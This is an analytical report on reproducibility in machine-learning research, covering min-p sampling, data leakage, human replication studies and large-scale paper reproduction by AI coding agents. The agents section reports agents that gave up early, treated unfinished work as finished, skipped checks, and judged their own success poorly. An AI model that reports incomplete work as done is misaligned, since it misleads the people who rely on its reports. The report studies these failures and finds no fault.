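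Unequal tuning continued after these studies. A language model's *sampler* picks the next token using the probabilities the model assigns. Basic sampling adjusts only the temperature. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a chosen fraction as probable as the most probable one. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 40%, min-p drops every token below 4%. Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in 2024 and claimed that it gave better and more varied text than the alternatives. ICLR 2025 selected their paper, its 18th highest-scoring submission, for a talk.

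In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined all the evidence for min-p. Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to rate texts for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p consistently beat top-p. Their paper did not mention the ratings for basic sampling, which made up a third of the published data. Their single test pooled all conditions, including one with a poor setting for top-p that they later told the critics to set aside.

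Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the ratings of 53 people, comparing min-p with each baseline at three temperatures for both quality and diversity. Five tests were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained so after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They correctly conclude that the data do not show min-p to be "consistently" better. However, min-p has the higher average in all 12 comparisons in their table, and chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 on average. The ratings are therefore better evidence for a small advantage than for none.

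The benchmark scores were weaker evidence for min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues ran four samplers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using open models from four families, 31 temperatures, three seeds and six values of each sampler's own setting, if it had one. For each sampler, they then drew the same number of these combinations at random, from one to 100, and took the best score, averaging it over 150 draws. With equal numbers of combinations, min-p did no better than the others. The experiment's two rounds took about 6,000 GPU hours, and the team lacked the budget to repeat it on GPQA, the other benchmark in the original paper.

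In a third test, a language model judged samples of creative writing. The original authors tried about twice as many combinations of settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. They reported the better of two win rates for min-p (52.01%, not 50.14%) and the worse of two for top-p (50.07%, not 50.43%). If the better figure is used for both, min-p still leads by 1.6 percentage points instead of 1.9, but the paper gave no error margins.

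This account of the original authors' replies comes from their critics. The authors confirmed that they had left out the ratings and added them to the final paper's table, though not to its conclusions. They objected that the critics had run GSM8K with a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied the command from the authors' public notebook. They reran everything in the standard format, and min-p then came out ahead on two of 12 models. The authors also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which had impressed three of the four reviewers. The number came from a search for "min-p" that returned many false matches.

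Their main reply was a new study with human raters. It used different participants, settings and scoring rules, and a complete story instead of three paragraphs. Min-p scored highest in some conditions, mostly at high temperatures, but all the samplers scored worse at high temperatures than at lower ones. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that min-p has no benefit for someone who only wants the best text. They accept that it may help people who need a high temperature, and that new evidence could change their view.

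Schaeffer and colleagues have an interest in the case, because a larger group led by Schaeffer used the min-p critique as the sample submission when it proposed a conference track for refutations in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025). The journal TMLR has since accepted the critique, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists it among the winners of an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2026. Other corrections never reach a journal. Schaeffer's group describes a researcher who found that the inventors of a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) had tuned its main rival badly. The researcher reported this only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a paper about it.

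### Data leakage

Choosing a model's settings by test score leaks a little information from the test set into the model. Other forms of leakage can do much more damage, especially when scientists in other fields use machine learning to support claims about the world. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage.

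| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the data that trained it |
| Joint pre-processing | They fill gaps or duplicate rare cases before dividing the data, so test cases influence training |
| Joint feature selection | They use the test data when deciding which variables to keep |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | The model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
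| Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from after the events it has to predict |
| Dependent samples | Images from one patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Sampling bias | The researchers leave borderline cases of autism out of the test |

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the last type stretches the term "leakage," since no information passes from the test set to the model. They include it because, like the other types, it makes the score too high for the population the claim is about.

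Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. The reviews found leakage affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These often-quoted totals are not error rates. Seven of the 41 reviews each report an error in only one paper, while one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. Among reviews that checked a whole sample, the affected share ranged from 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers to all 17 papers on satellite images.

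The true number of affected papers is certainly higher, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, and many fields have had no review. In AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total probably a vast underestimate. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers check each other's work more. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a prominent example, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

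### Predicting civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined one field themselves, the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists had begun to use complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and some reported far better results than with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan selected the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, all published in leading journals, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better.

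In one of the four papers, the authors filled in missing values for the training and test data together. In two others, they misused a dataset that someone else had filled in. Data on poor or unstable countries often have gaps. If a program fills them using the whole table, including the column that records whether war broke out, the filled-in values can contain information about the outcome. In the fourth paper, some variables were proxies for the outcome. Leakage also raised the scores of logistic regression, but complex models gained more because they are better at picking up such accidental patterns.

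Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three of the four papers, the complex models were no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, the complex models' lead in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random war case above a random peaceful one) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regression models were competitive even though researchers had designed them to explain past wars, not to predict new ones.

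None of these errors were visible in the text of the four papers. Kapoor and Narayanan could find them because the papers shared their code and data, and they could not check papers that shared neither. Audits like those of Coakley and colleagues would have given all four papers full marks for sharing.

Even without leakage, the field's comparisons were often too uncertain to rank the models. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance tests or error margins. One paper reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of its four baselines.

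### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best evidence on the other side comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for many years to compare image classifiers. Because everyone used the same test photographs, the field might have been choosing models that happened to suit them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. The models scored lower, but their ranking largely held.

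This is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet was real and that years of reusing one test set had not misled researchers about which models were better. The size of the standard test set helps explain why. It has 50,000 images, so the score of a model that is right 75% of the time varies by only about 0.2 points by chance. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points too high, far less than the improvements over those years. Smaller test sets, like the one with 11 outbreaks of war, don't protect against this kind of error. The lower scores matter to anyone who plans to use a model, since accuracy on a benchmark can overstate accuracy on new photographs of the same kind.

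The ImageNet result does not address the complaint about weak baselines, because Recht and colleagues tested finished models without retuning them. If someone ran the two hypothetical networks on 10,000 new animal photographs, the newer one would probably win again, because nobody would have tuned the older one further. New test data can reveal leakage from the old test set or overuse of it, but detecting unequal tuning requires retraining the baseline with equal effort.

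## Replication attempts by people

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues set out to re-compare 18 recommender methods but had to drop 11 because they could not get working code or usable data. Other researchers have studied reproduction itself. They try to reproduce published results, count how often they succeed, and look for what the reproducible papers have in common. Unlike an audit, such an attempt shows whether a result can be reproduced, but it can take days or months, so the samples are small or unusual.

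### One person and 255 papers

The best-known study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), covers one person's attempts to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017, each proposing at least one new method. Raff had been implementing the methods from scratch since 2012, largely for JSAT, Raff's own machine-learning library, and had kept notes. Raff excluded papers by friends and close colleagues, and any paper whose released code Raff had read before managing to reproduce the paper. The second exclusion probably raises the success rate, because readers turn to the code most often when they cannot work from the text.

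Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He accepted a 300-fold speed-up where the paper claimed 700-fold, because both are in the hundreds. If a paper claimed that its method beat others, Raff's version had to beat them at least 90% as often as the paper reported. As a last resort, he accepted a number within 10% of the published one, or judged by eye. Under the 10% rule alone, a hypothetical animal classifier with a published accuracy of 94% would pass at any accuracy above 84.6%, even if an older network did better.

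By these rules 162 papers, or 63.5%, succeeded. Raff then compared the successes and failures on 26 features.

| Feature | Group | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed before the code was complete | One | 45 of 45 |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Emphasis | Experiments | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | Balanced | 65 of 91 (71%) |
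| | Theory | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Hyperparameters | Given | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | Not given | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pseudocode | Close to real code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| | Ordinary | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Terse steps that refer to other pages | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Length of program | Up to 500 lines | 82 of 103 (80%) |
| | Over 1,500 lines | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Hardware | Consumer GPU | 24 of 29 (83%) |
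| | Desktop computer | 135 of 213 (63%) |
| | Cluster of computers | 0 of 10 |
| Authors' code | Released | 92 of 136 (68%) |
| | Not released | 70 of 119 (59%) |

Ten features had a statistically significant link with success, where one or two would be expected by chance in 26 tests. Eight of the ten remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the number of equations per page (fewer was better) and the number of tables (more was better) did not. Raff found no significant link with the year of publication, the venue, an appendix or a simplified example problem.

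Readability had the strongest link to successful replication, but the link is partly circular. Raff measured readability by how many readings an implementation took, and a paper that is hard to implement gets read more times. The result for hyperparameters is easier to interpret because anyone can check whether a paper lists them.

Raff never used the authors' code, so comparing papers with and without released code shows only whether authors who release code also write papers that others can reproduce without it. The success rate was nine percentage points higher for those authors, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +21 points, so a modest link remains possible. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff calls sharing code "not a panacea" and recalls that half the people who reacted at NeurIPS were certain that released code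 would be associated with success, while the other half found it obvious that it would not.

Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the other 24. The replies may have supplied missing details or encouraged Raff to keep going, or authors who reply may also write more careful papers. Gundersen and colleagues describe this as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after contact with authors, but the 63.5% already includes the 22 successes. If none of those 22 would have succeeded without a reply, the papers alone were enough in 140 of 255 cases, or 55%.

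Raff did not record why attempts failed, but recalls unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that readers had to derive themselves, and small unstated settings that made a large difference. Raff rarely suspected that a published result was false, but checked each paper's claims as stated, so a badly tuned baseline could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How long success takes

One of the 162 successes took four and a half years of intermittent work, and would have been recorded as a failure if the reader had stopped after four. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) therefore applies a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A successful reproduction corresponds to a patient's death, and a failed attempt corresponds to a patient who was still alive when the study ended.

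Raff could measure how long 90 of the 162 successful replications took, from the day he added the paper to a reference manager to the day the finished code appeared on GitHub. The median was 53.5 days, but a few papers took years, which raised the average to 218.8. These are calendar days, so they include time spent on holidays, other jobs and other papers.

The analysis uses the Cox model, λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(βx), where λ is the rate at which unfinished attempts succeed on day *t*, λ₀ is a base rate that all papers share, and *x* describes the paper. Excellent readability multiplied the rate by 4.46 and low readability by 0.27. Raff presents these figures as changes in the time needed, which is exact only if the rate stays constant over time.

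There are two reasons to treat these results as rough. First, Raff had no durations for the 93 failures and assigned each one the average of 218.8 days, so more than half of the durations in the model are assumptions. Using the median instead led to similar conclusions. Second, the findings depend on the form of the model. Raff found no effect of publication year with a simple model, but found with a more flexible one that reproduction times have risen since 2005. Raff takes the rise as support for claims of a crisis, although the first study had found no change in success rates over 35 years. The reproduction times also come from only one person's work, so they are weak evidence of a trend across the field.

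Researchers disagree about whether Raff's 63.5% replication rate is too high or too low. Raff calls it a lower bound, since specialists could succeed where Raff failed. Raff could not replicate any of the six Bayesian papers or the four on fairness, but doubts that those fields are irreproducible. Gundersen and colleagues think the rate is probably too high, because implementing many similar methods made the later ones easier. Raff's data give this little support, since the success rate was not significantly higher for papers first attempted in later years. The larger problem is that nobody knows how representative Raff's selection of papers is of the literature. Raff estimates that a better sample would take 125 people working under the same conditions a combined thousand years of effort.

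### Forty hours for each highly cited paper

To avoid choosing papers by interest, Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited experimental AI papers in the Scopus database from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, as of January 2018. Half of the 30 papers have more than 1,666 citations. The team excluded eight that needed unavailable data or hardware, leaving 22. It reused the original data, so its attempts were reproductions where code existed and independent reproductions where it did not, although the paper's subtitle calls the work a replication study.

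The team worked on each paper for at most 40 hours and did not write to authors, because it believed a paper should contain what a reader needs. It counted each method on each dataset as one experiment. It called a paper a success if every experiment it finished agreed with the original, and a partial success if only some did.

| What the authors shared | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
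|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The first row gives the 86% and the second the 33% that Coakley and colleagues later applied to 56,800 papers. These rates depend on generous definitions. The team finished every experiment in only three papers. In four of the six papers counted as successes, it completed half the experiments or fewer, including one paper where it completed one of ten. One paper counted as a partial success had 68 experiments, of which the team ran about eight and found one that agreed.

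The statistical significance of the effect of sharing code depends on how one counts successes. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the successes at least as unevenly between the two groups. If partial successes count, the team reproduced six of seven papers with code and five of 15 without, and *p* is 0.06. If only full successes count, the figures are five of seven and one of 15, and *p* is 0.004. If partial successes count but one leaves out the five papers with no result, because the team never learned whether they would reproduce, *p* is 0.30. Code very probably helps, partly because a team that has it can spend its 40 hours running experiments instead of writing programs, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study that reran eight papers on language processing, all with open code and data, and succeeded with only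 25%.

The sample cannot establish their other finding, that faults in released code were not associated with failure. Most of the code faults they list could occur only in the seven papers that had shared readable code, and six of those succeeded, so almost any fault would have looked harmless. They encountered poorly documented code only once. They also fitted a statistical model to the 22 papers, with a weight for each of 20 kinds of problem, and it classified 91% of the papers correctly. They did not test it on other papers, so the score mainly shows that a model with 20 weights can fit 22 papers.

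Problems with data look more serious. Five papers named a dataset that did not match the version online, and four did not explain how the data had been split. None of these papers reproduced. Since half the sample failed, five papers picked in advance would all fail by chance about 2% of the time. This is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than that figure implies because a search through 20 kinds of problem is more likely to turn up such a pattern by chance.

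### Published reports in ReScience C

A larger collection of replication attempts comes from ReScience C, a free, peer-reviewed journal. According to *ARA* (2026), which describes a system for assessing reproducibility automatically, the journal specialises in independent reimplementations of published studies and requires complete open code and a report on whether they reproduced the original results. The journal calls these replications, though most reuse the original datasets. Many come from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which teams, often of students, choose a recent paper and test its claims.

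Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti (2023) read 142 of the journal's reports for *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts*. They classed 115 of the original studies (81%) as reproduced, 13 (9%) as partly reproduced and 14 (10%) as not reproduced. In half of the studies, the hyperparameters were scattered across places such as the text, the code and the program's default values. Teams that took the values from the text failed at a higher rate than teams that took them from the code.

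*Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* (2023) draws on 70 reports from the challenge's 2020 and 2021 editions, most of which are probably also among the 142. The report template asks teams what was easy and what was difficult. These reports and the counts by Fostiropoulos and colleagues together suggest that a typical team confirms the main result and spends much of its effort finding settings that the original authors did not put in one place.

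The collection is weaker evidence about causes. The studies that failed lacked code about 16% more often than the others, and hyperparameters about 20% more often. With 14 outright failures, gaps of that size amount to two or three papers. Fostiropoulos and colleagues also examined 204 code repositories, 132 from the reproducing teams and 72 from the original authors. Success had a correlation of −0.20 with using several experiment-management tools at once and 0.15 with keeping all settings in one file. These correlations account for about 4% and 2% of the variation in outcomes, which is little support for their recommendation that researchers adopt a single framework.

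They make a better case with an experiment on tuning. Using NATS-Bench, which contains the results of 39,419 training runs, they applied six search strategies to estimate how well one family of image classifiers performs. Random sampling came within about 6% of the true figure, while a popular strategy that concentrates on promising settings overestimated it by far the most. Two teams with complete documentation can therefore still disagree if they search for settings differently.

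The 81% probably overstates how often results hold in general. Teams tend to choose papers they think they can finish replicating, and a team that gets nothing to run has little to publish.

### Why nobody should average the rates

| Study | Papers | Use of authors' code | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 of interest to one person | Never | 75% of claims | 64% |
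| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 highly cited, with public data | If available | At least one experiment agrees | 50% |
| Fostiropoulos and colleagues | 142 with a published report | Sometimes | The report's verdict | 81% |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 18 on recommender systems | Always | Working code and usable data | 39% |

An average of these rates would describe no group of papers. The differences between them need not mean that some areas of research are sounder than others, because a change of definition can move the rate of a single study just as far. The 22 papers of Gundersen and colleagues show this:

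| Rule | Rate |
|---|---|
| At least one finished experiment agrees, leaving out papers with no result | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| At least one finished experiment agrees | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| The same, counting the eight excluded papers as failures | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Every finished experiment agrees | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| At least 75% of all the paper's experiments agree | 2 of 22 (9%) |

The last rule comes close to Raff's, with experiments in place of claims. One further paper missed it by a single percentage point.

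Social scientists have had the same difficulty, despite far larger resources. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), in *Nature*, reports replications with new data, whose success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures of success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the 13 measures in simulations and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. The same surely applies to many machine-learning results that rest on one run by the original researchers and one by somebody else.

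### What 67 teams found in psychology

The closest comparison from another field avoids some of these problems because every team followed one protocol. The Institute for Replication recruited 67 teams to reproduce 64 articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarises the 67 reports.

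| Starting point | Fully reproduced | Partly | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

The final dataset is what remains after researchers have cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables. For the animal classifier, the raw data would be the whole collection, and the final dataset would be the 9,800 test photographs left after the authors deleted 200.

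Missing files explain much of the gap. The final dataset was fully available in 50 packages, but only 31 had complete raw data, and 31 had complete data-cleaning scripts. If all the full successes came from packages with complete data, 78% of those with the final dataset succeeded (39 of 50), compared with 61% of those with raw data (19 of 31). That narrows the gap from 30 points to 17. Gundersen and colleagues' problems with mismatched and undivided datasets arose at the same early stage of the work.

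The similarity between psychology's 58.2% and Raff's 63.5% is a coincidence, since the psychology teams could use the original scripts, while Raff had to write every program. The psychology result is in one way more worrying, because four in ten articles did not fully reproduce even though they were recent and involved no neural networks to train.

Teams found coding or reporting errors in 63% of cases. Most were minor, but in 17 of the 67 reports at least one problem could have changed an estimate, its statistical significance or its interpretation.

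Documentation was more closely linked to success here than in the study by Gundersen and colleagues. When a package had a clear readme file, 14 of 16 reports fully reproduced the article from the final dataset. With an unclear readme, 14 of 29 did, about the same share as with no readme (11 of 22). Brodeur and colleagues point out that researchers who write clear instructions may be better organised, so the comparison cannot show that the readme caused the success.

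An experiment with coding agents comes closer to isolating the effect of documentation. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a workflow that supplements a machine-learning paper and its repository with what someone learned while reproducing the work, such as installation steps, scripts to launch each experiment, and corrections with their reasons. Four agents' success rates rose by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points when they worked from the improved files. People may need different instructions from agents, but the gain suggests that documentation still matters after the code has been posted.

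## Large-scale reproduction by AI agents

Raff estimated that a better sample of reproduction attempts would take a combined thousand years of human work. Much of that work is installing software, writing programs from a description and waiting for them to run. *Coding agents*, AI systems that read files, write code and run it over many steps with little human help, can now do a lot of it. In the summer of 2026, a company and a large group of volunteers used them to test more than 2,000 papers from the ICML conference. Few papers had all their claims confirmed. But an agent can fail to reproduce a result because the paper is wrong, because the agent made a mistake or because it ran out of computing time, and the best-known figures don't separate these causes.

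### From the paper to a verdict

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes the usual order of work in *Reproducing ICML 2026*, its instructions for agents. The agent reads the paper and works through a list of its main claims. For the invented animal classifier, these might be that the new network is 94.0% accurate, that the older one is 92.9% accurate, and that the new one is therefore better. The agent then looks for the code, the photographs and the trained weights. If the authors released no code, it has to write the program from the paper. Next it installs the software packages the program needs and resolves any version conflicts. It then runs a smoke test, a short trial on a little data, to check that the program works. The agent pays for time on a large GPU only after this test.

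When the run ends, the agent needs a rule for how close is close enough. The rule in *ReproBridge* starts from five reruns by people, with average *x̄* and standard deviation *s*. The published score counts as reproduced if it lies within *r* of that average, where *r* is the larger of two quantities:

*r* = max(2.78 × *s*√(1 + 1/5), 1% of *x̄*)

The 2.78 gives a 95% range when there are only five observations, and the 1/5 allows for error in their average. An agent's result has to fall within the same range. Suppose five people rerun the animal classifier and get the same scores as the authors' five runs on the full test set, which average 93.1% with an *s* of 0.27. The first quantity is then 0.83 points and the second is 0.93, so the range runs from 92.2% to 94.0%. The published 94.0% just passes, even though the authors picked their best run and deleted 200 blurred photographs, because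 a range wide enough to allow for random variation also admits some inflated scores.

Finally, the agent has to leave a record. Hugging Face's agents ran their experiments through a program that saved the exact command, scripts, output and running time in a public "logbook". A second language model, called the judge or auditor, reads such records and gives a verdict, because agents judge their own success poorly.

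### SAI's audit of the ICML 2026 talks

ICML received 23,918 submissions in 2026 and chose 168 (about 0.7%) for talks. In July, SAI, an American company that sells reviews of research, published the results of its attempt to reproduce all 168. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, co-founded the company. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the fullest account. SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and checked the results against each of the paper's claims. Only 104 papers had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, so it reproduced at least one paper without public code.

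SAI scored each paper by its *claim-level reproduction rate*, the share of its separately listed claims that the rerun confirmed. The median rate was between 28% and 30%, whether SAI required papers to have at least one, three or five checkable claims. Thirty-four papers had rates above 40%, and eight had rates above 80%.

Press reports differ on how many papers these 34 and eight came from. 机器之心 uses all 105 reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, uses the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The smaller total is more likely, since a percentage means little for a paper with one or two claims, and 机器之心 also mentions the five-claim cut-off in its account of the medians. The choice makes little difference, because the share of papers above 40% is 37% of the 92 or 32% of the 105, and the share above 80% is 9% or 8%. 程 also calls the remaining 58 of the 92 papers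 impossible to reproduce. That is wrong, because the 58 would include a paper with 40% of its claims confirmed, or one whose experiments SAI could not afford to run.

When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median rose from between 28% and 30% to between 42% and 50%. For papers with at least three claims, it was 42%. The lower range is the share of a paper that SAI managed to confirm, so authors are marked down for SAI's lack of hardware. The higher range is too generous to them, since some of the experiments that did not run may have failed to start because a file was missing.

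The authors clearly caused some of the failures. SAI encountered code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken packages, and results that differed from the published ones. Four papers depended on models that their owners had since withdrawn. One team promoted its method mainly for training only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the version it released had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another team published a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its repository contained neither the judge nor any script to produce the table.

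SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900, but 17 of the 105 papers would cost over $100,000 and the most expensive almost $2.2 million. University groups with discounted or shared machines would pay less, but no volunteer reviewer could spend even the median. SAI has a commercial interest in showing that published papers need checking. Its results are also harder to assess than those of an academic benchmark because the press accounts do not include how often its agents fail to reproduce sound results.

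The score also depends on how the agent divides a paper into claims. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent worked on four papers in twelve runs and met all 158 of the targets it had set itself, but it split the same paper into different targets from one run to the next. If one agent lists the animal classifier's overall accuracy as a single claim and another lists the accuracy for each of the ten animals, a missing test script counts against one claim in the first case and ten in the second. SAI's median barely changed with the minimum number of claims, which suggests that small papers didn't skew it but doesn't test whether the way claims are divided affects the score.

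### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

Hugging Face and alphaXiv, which makes software for reproducing papers, opened reproduction to anyone from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants chose accepted ICML papers, had their own coding agents try to reproduce them, and published logbooks. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 extracted claims.

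| Outcome (the groups overlap) | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced (266 papers) | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Different teams reached conflicting results (242 papers) | 11% |

Confirming one claim is a low standard, and papers had about three logbooks on average, each another chance to meet it. The 11% figure for conflicting results, however, understates disagreement, because a paper with only one logbook cannot have conflicting results. The rate must be higher among papers that several teams tried.

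The challenge's scoring rule shaped what participants did. A logbook earned two points for each claim that it fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for a "toy-scale" reproduction and nothing otherwise (Hugging Face, 2026). Giving equal points for reproducing and falsifying removed the usual reward for agreeing with a paper. But a participant whose run proved nothing got no points unless the judge accepted it as a falsification, and there was no penalty for wrong verdicts. The leaderboard added up points over all papers, which favoured many quick attempts over one careful one. Participants published an average of 5.6 logbooks each in 19 days.

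In one entry, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant tested whether a model solved more of ten problems when it could try several times, and defended the test as a stand-in for what most ICML papers on language models claim. The model solved no extra problems. The logbook included an estimate that the entry would earn one point for each of two toy-scale claims.

Funding for compute was also limited. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the challenge's front page, offered $20 of GPU credit to the first 750 people who asked, and the slots ran out by 17 July, two days after the start. At least 471 participants therefore had no credit. At $2 an hour for an H100, a data-centre GPU, $20 buys ten hours, while SAI's median estimate for a full rerun is 445 times as much. Participants probably favoured papers and claims that were cheap to test, and Abid confirms that missing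 artifacts and small-scale tests explain many of the inconclusive results.

Participants could also replace a closed model with a similar open one, as long as the closed model was not the paper's own contribution and they recorded the change in the logbook. Hugging Face counted this as a full reproduction, but as this report uses the terms, it is a replication because the set-up has changed. A different score therefore does not necessarily mean that the original result was wrong.

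Small budgets can produce false confirmations as well as false failures. Abid describes some claims that held in short experiments and failed only in longer ones, so an agent that stopped early would have wrongly confirmed them. Participants also found a faulty theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the paper, and a benchmark score distorted by padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long). Authors confirmed several such findings and began corrections. Other supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong when reviewed. The organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, but not the rest of the 6,816 logbooks.

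### What agents can reproduce without help

AI agents quickly became far better at reproducing research. In *PaperBench*, a 2025 test in which agents had to replicate 20 ICML papers from scratch, the best agent earned 21.0% of the available marks, less than PhD researchers earned on some of the same papers. By 2026, agents had almost solved CORE-Bench, in which they rerun released code that is known to work.

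In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) grouped 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by the materials released with them. For each paper, they chose in advance one number to reproduce and an acceptable margin of error. The number came from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim. For one paper, this was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. They ran four agents once on each paper, with a limit of up to 96 hours of H100 time, depending on the paper.

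| The authors released | Papers | Best agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, so the agent must train the model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, so the agent must write it | 33 | 5 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed best in the first two groups and Muse Spark 1.2 in the third, where DeepSeek reproduced four papers. Together, the four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, reproducing 22% of the results with released code and 10% of those without.

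DeepSeek's drop from the first group to the third was 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Its drop from the first to the second was 1.2 standard errors, which could be chance, and the other agents' results for the two groups with code were within nine points of each other. Missing code therefore seems to hurt reproduction more than missing weights does. But authors who release code may also write clearer papers, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

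These rates are probably below what the strongest agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. The rates may also be too high for NeurIPS as a whole, because the benchmark excludes papers that need a paid model and those that are most expensive to reproduce. Among the papers whose artifacts Salunkhe and colleagues could classify, 33% had released everything, 44% everything but the weights, and 13% no code. Weighting DeepSeek's results by these shares gives about 30%, close to the 27 papers in 100 that it reproduced.

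The agents rarely succeeded fully, but the better ones often came close. On papers without released weights, DeepSeek and Muse Spark got at least a partial result in about two-thirds of attempts, while the weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, did so in nine of 33. In 76 failed runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the accepted margin. Because no humans reran the experiments on the same machines, Salunkhe and colleagues could not distinguish the agent's errors from ordinary variation between runs or from errors in the paper.

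The other failures look more like bad working habits. In 63 runs the agent wrote its own implementation of the method and never checked any part of it against a number in the paper. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file. Stronger agents skipped the check less often but were no better at picking the right file. The authors caused some of the confusion, since the released settings for seven papers differed from those in the text. Successful agents mostly ran the authors' main script and, where they had to rebuild something, compared it with a published figure before paying for a long run.

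The agents rarely ran out of time. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU budget on average. In the group of papers that needed the most compute, the agents used about 6% and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. They gave up early or treated the work as finished. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers needing more compute are also more complicated. Running out is more common under a tight limit, as in NatureBench, a benchmark that allows four hours per task and attributes 24.4% of its failed runs to a shortage of time or budget.

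### Results that people had already reproduced

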